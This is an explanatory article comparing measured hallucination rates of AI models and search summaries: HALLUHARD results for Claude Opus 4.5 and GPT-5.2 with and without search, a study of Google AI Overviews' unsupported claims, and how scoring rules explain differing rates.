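HALLUHARD, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, compares answers with and without search in four fields. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had planned to be 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from abstracts of scientific papers, half of which have only 5 to 30 citations. The medical questions come from published guidelines. The papers and guidelines are old enough that the models could have seen them in training.

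A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so the tested model answers three times. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

In law, research and medicine, a program judges the answers claim by claim.

1. A language model extracts the atomic claims that come with a citation, and the program samples five from each answer.
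2. For each claim, the program searches the web up to five times and opens the most promising pages and PDFs.
3. It selects the most relevant parts of these texts, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A model decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If it cannot decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole response for software that does not exist. A response fails if it installs an invented package, imports something a package does not contain, or calls a nonexistent function, such as "read_jsonl" in the data library pandas. Even a long program fails the same way whether it contains one invented function or ten, so the coding rates are shares of responses, while the other rates are shares of claims.

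Under these strict rules, a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. In the legal questions, it also fails if the citation has the wrong year, even when the case supports the point. A true statement can therefore count as hallucinated if it cites the wrong source. Claims without a citation and admissions of uncertainty do not count.

### Where search helped

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%. For GPT-5.2 with thinking on, it lowered the rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. That 15.6-point drop is larger than the 11-point improvement of GPT-5.2 without search over GPT-5, released four months earlier.

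| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Both models improved most with search in research and medicine, where they had done worst without it. Opus did slightly worse at coding with search, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Opus gave about 20 more faulty coding responses out of 600. Most of that increase came from Elixir, a less common programming language, where the rate of faulty responses rose from 23.3% to 32.0%, while the rate for R did not change.

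GPT-5.2's rate in law also changed by more than two points when Fan and colleagues varied only how much the model reasoned before answering. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium effort (the default, used in the table) and 25.7% at high effort. The rate at high effort without search was about ten points lower than at default effort with search, but nobody tested high effort with search. Extra reasoning barely lowered Opus's rate on the same questions, while search lowered it by 12 points. The best way to reduce unsupported legal claims seems to depend on the model.

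### Correct references to sources that do not support the claim

Search eliminated a larger proportion of reference failures than of content-grounding failures. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a reference failure fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with a content-grounding failure fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and content-grounding failures from 83.9% to 29.5%.

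These figures overlap, but subtracting the reference failures from the overall rates gives the rate of claims that cite a source correctly and misreport its contents.

| Cited claims on research questions | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Correct reference, unsupported content | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
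| Correct reference, supported content | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

The middle row barely changed for GPT-5.2. With search, it gave references that a reader could nearly always find, but the source did not support the claim in about half of the cases, compared with about a quarter for Opus.

Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are easier to get right because they appear in many places online, while a paper's details appear only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so they had only extracts and abstracts to work from. Models tend to invent details about the parts of a source they have not read.

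Opus also cited encyclopedia pages far more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easy to open and state general facts plainly, so some of Opus's lead may come from citing easier sources rather than from reporting them more carefully. Someone who needs evidence from the original research would get less from those citations than they might expect from the rates.

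### False references that come back

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning. As evidence, they counted the false references in first answers to research questions and checked how many appeared again.

| Model, without search | False references in first answers | Repeated later | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
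| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Self-conditioning may not explain the whole increase. The model playing the user is told to ask specific follow-up questions, which require details that are easier to get wrong. In coding, the rate fell in later turns, apparently because the conversation moved from building a whole program to fixing one function. The test does not separate the effect of narrower questions from the effect of earlier mistakes.

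All these counts come from runs without search. A model with search produces fewer false references, so it would have fewer to repeat, but it might still repeat a wrong account of what a real source contains. On the research questions with search, such wrong accounts were far more common than false references, but Fan and colleagues did not count how often models repeated them.

### How much weight the 30% can bear

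The judging program can be wrong. In the small comparison with two postgraduates, it disagreed with them about content for 12% of claims. A measured rate of 30% could therefore correspond to a true rate of anywhere from 18%, if every disagreement were a false alarm, to 42%, if every one were a missed error. The two kinds of mistake probably cancel out in part, but the exact percentage is less reliable than the comparison between runs with and without search, which used the same judge.

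Sampling adds a smaller uncertainty. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each field with citations, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model and field. Taking five claims from each answer prevents a model from improving its rate by writing less, but the rate then does not reflect how many errors a reader meets, which grows with the length of the answer.

The difficulty of the questions matters most. Half of the research questions concern papers that few people have cited, and the follow-up questions push for more detail. The 30% figure is therefore closer to what a specialist might see when asking for precise, sourced details. It does not estimate how often Opus is wrong in everyday use, because ordinary users ask many easier questions.

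Both models are now about a year old. A vendor's compilation lists GPT-6 Astra with search at 27.2% unsupported claims. That test used a revised set of questions, so the difference from GPT-5.2's 38.2% may partly reflect the revision rather than progress. If the 27.2% figure is right, more than a quarter of the model's claims are still unsupported, even though it finds passages in very long inputs almost perfectly.

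### Legal tools and search engines in 2025

Well before HALLUHARD, companies had promised that retrieval would solve the problem. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of cases. Those tools are now old, but Fan and colleagues took most of HALLUHARD's legal questions from this study and added 50 based on past California bar exams.

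HALLUHARD is therefore also a newer legal test, though of general models rather than specialist products. With search, the hallucination rate was 33.0% for Opus and 35.6% for GPT-5.2. These rates do not show that general models in 2026 were worse than legal tools in 2025, because Magesh and colleagues judged whole answers, while Fan and colleagues judged single claims over three turns and failed any citation with an incorrect detail. A lawyer could reasonably conclude from either test that someone has to open the cited cases.

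Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from March 2025, compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. The companies have since replaced the models, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI Overviews, short summaries with links to sources, above its ordinary search results, so many people now read AI answers without choosing to. Google reports that the summaries have more than two billion users. A Gemini model writes them from retrieved web pages, which makes them a form of RAG. Google has said that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might".

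For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions.

The software saved each Overview and the pages it cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into atomic claims and compared each claim with the full text of all the pages its Overview cited. The table gives the verdicts for 98,020 claims.

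| Verdict | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A source clearly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| The sources support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. One source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. |
| The sources disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One source dated it to 2023. |
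| A source contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. The source describes a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. |
| No source mentions it | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS. |

Xu and colleagues count the last three groups as unsupported, which gives 11.0%. Petrova (2026) reported the result to a wider audience as one claim in nine, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. The figure measures whether claims were supported, not whether they were true. AXS may well have sold Coachella tickets, but the study did not check.

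Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and 41.9% of Overviews had no unsupported claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of Overviews would have had none. Unsupported claims therefore cluster in some Overviews, and in 2.7% of Overviews fewer than half of the claims had support. Some clustering is natural because some topics are harder to check.

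Only 48.2% of the claims in the climate category had support, but most of those queries asked for weather forecasts. Google takes forecasts from a live feed, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the software saved them, hours or days later. Announcements of school closures caused the same problem. The true rate of unsupported claims is therefore probably lower than 11%.

The software also did not read pages on social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. Overviews that cited at least one such page contained more than half of the claims that a source contradicted or that no source seemed to mention. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, since a video is unlikely to support a claim that another cited page contradicts. The real rate is probably between 5% and 11%.

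Two annotators relabelled 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient. Splitting the text was less reliable than checking it, and missed about 17% of the facts in the Overviews, so the study did not check those.

Health had one of the better results, with 94.8% of claims supported and about one in 19 unsupported. In politics, 93.7% of claims were supported. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter standards where errors can do harm.

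More credible sources do not seem to solve the problem. The sites that Overviews cited had an average credibility score of 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for all the results on the same page. That advantage disappears if the comparison includes only the first few results, which people are most likely to open. Xu and colleagues found little relation between the quality of the sources and the share of claims they supported. Similarly, on the research questions in HALLUHARD, GPT-5.2 usually cited a real paper but often misreported it.

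Someone who reads only the Overview cannot tell when a cited page contradicts it. Fewer people now open those pages. A randomised experiment cited by Xu and colleagues found that Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* includes advice for site owners whose content an answer misattributes, but the owners must first discover the error. Mistakes can also have legal consequences, as Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.

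### Why one test finds 11% and another 30%

Overviews do better than the models in HALLUHARD partly because their task is easier. Just over half of the trending queries were about sports, and many web pages cover any recent game. Google can also decline to show an Overview, and says it shows one only when it has high confidence in the quality. The models in HALLUHARD could also decline to answer, but each question asked for a detailed answer with citations.

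The two tests also used different rules. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the Overview supported it, and the typical Overview cited eight. Fan and colleagues required support from the specific source attached to the claim, and they failed claims with partial support. If Xu and colleagues had failed loosely supported claims, their rate of unsupported claims would have been 15.4% instead of 11.0%.

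Measured hallucination rates are much lower on LongFact, a set of questions that Wei and colleagues published with SAFE, which asks for long answers on well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact without web browsing. On HALLUHARD, also without search, the best GPT-5 model had a rate of 64.8%. Retrieval cannot explain that gap, because the models did not use it in either test.

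Part of the gap comes from the questions, since models recall widely covered facts far better than obscure ones. The rest comes from the scoring, since a checker for LongFact looks for support anywhere on the web, while HALLUHARD checks whether the cited source supports the claim. The hypothetical answer below, which contains 100 claims, gets very different scores under the two rules.

| Kind of claim | Number | Checked against the web | Checked against the cited source |
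| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, and the source supports it | 70 | Pass | Pass |
| True, but the source supports only part of it | 15 | Pass | Fail |
| True, but the source does not mention it | 8 | Pass | Fail |
| True, but the reference is wrong | 6 | Pass | Fail |
| False | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| Hallucination rate | | 1% | 30% |

Both rates describe this answer correctly. The first matters more to someone who wants to learn about a subject, and the second to someone who has to defend each statement with its source. But the example makes the failures look more harmless than they are. HALLUHARD does not record how many unsupported claims are true, and on obscure subjects many of them are probably false.

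With search, GPT-4o answered 90% of the short questions in SimpleQA correctly, and GPT-5 with thinking answered 95.1%. About 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers, so little room for improvement remains. Each question asks for one undisputed fact, which a search engine can usually find. A long answer requires the model to find many facts and report each one accurately, so a high score on SimpleQA is a poor guide to the accuracy of a report.

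### Why tests without tools cannot stand in for tests with search

A model's score without search is also a poor guide to its score with search. GPT-5.2 had a lower hallucination rate on HALLUHARD than Opus without search (53.8% against 60.0%) but a higher one with it (38.2% against 30.2%). A developer who used the scores without search to choose a model for a research assistant with web access would have picked the worse one.

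The reversal makes sense because a model without search has to recall facts and recognise when it cannot, while a model with search has to write good queries, choose sources and report them accurately.

Only two of the 17 configurations in the main comparison used search. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open models with search because their providers' interfaces did not have it built in. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 61.9% is close to that of Opus without search, but this does not show that search would halve Gemini's rate too, or the rates of the other models in the comparison, whose averages without search run up to 85.1%.

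Tests without tools help identify where search is most needed. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented things, such as the height of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar. In art and research, where the researchers could compare the two kinds directly, models more often declined to answer about invented items and more often made up answers about real but obscure ones. Obscure items probably appear in the training data enough to seem familiar but not enough for models to learn the details.

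This is a problem for systems that search only when the model seems unsure. The model is most likely to seem unsure about things that do not exist, for which a search would find nothing, and less likely to seem unsure about obscure facts that a search could find. For questions about little-known papers, people or products, a developer would do better to make the system search every time and open the full source before answering.
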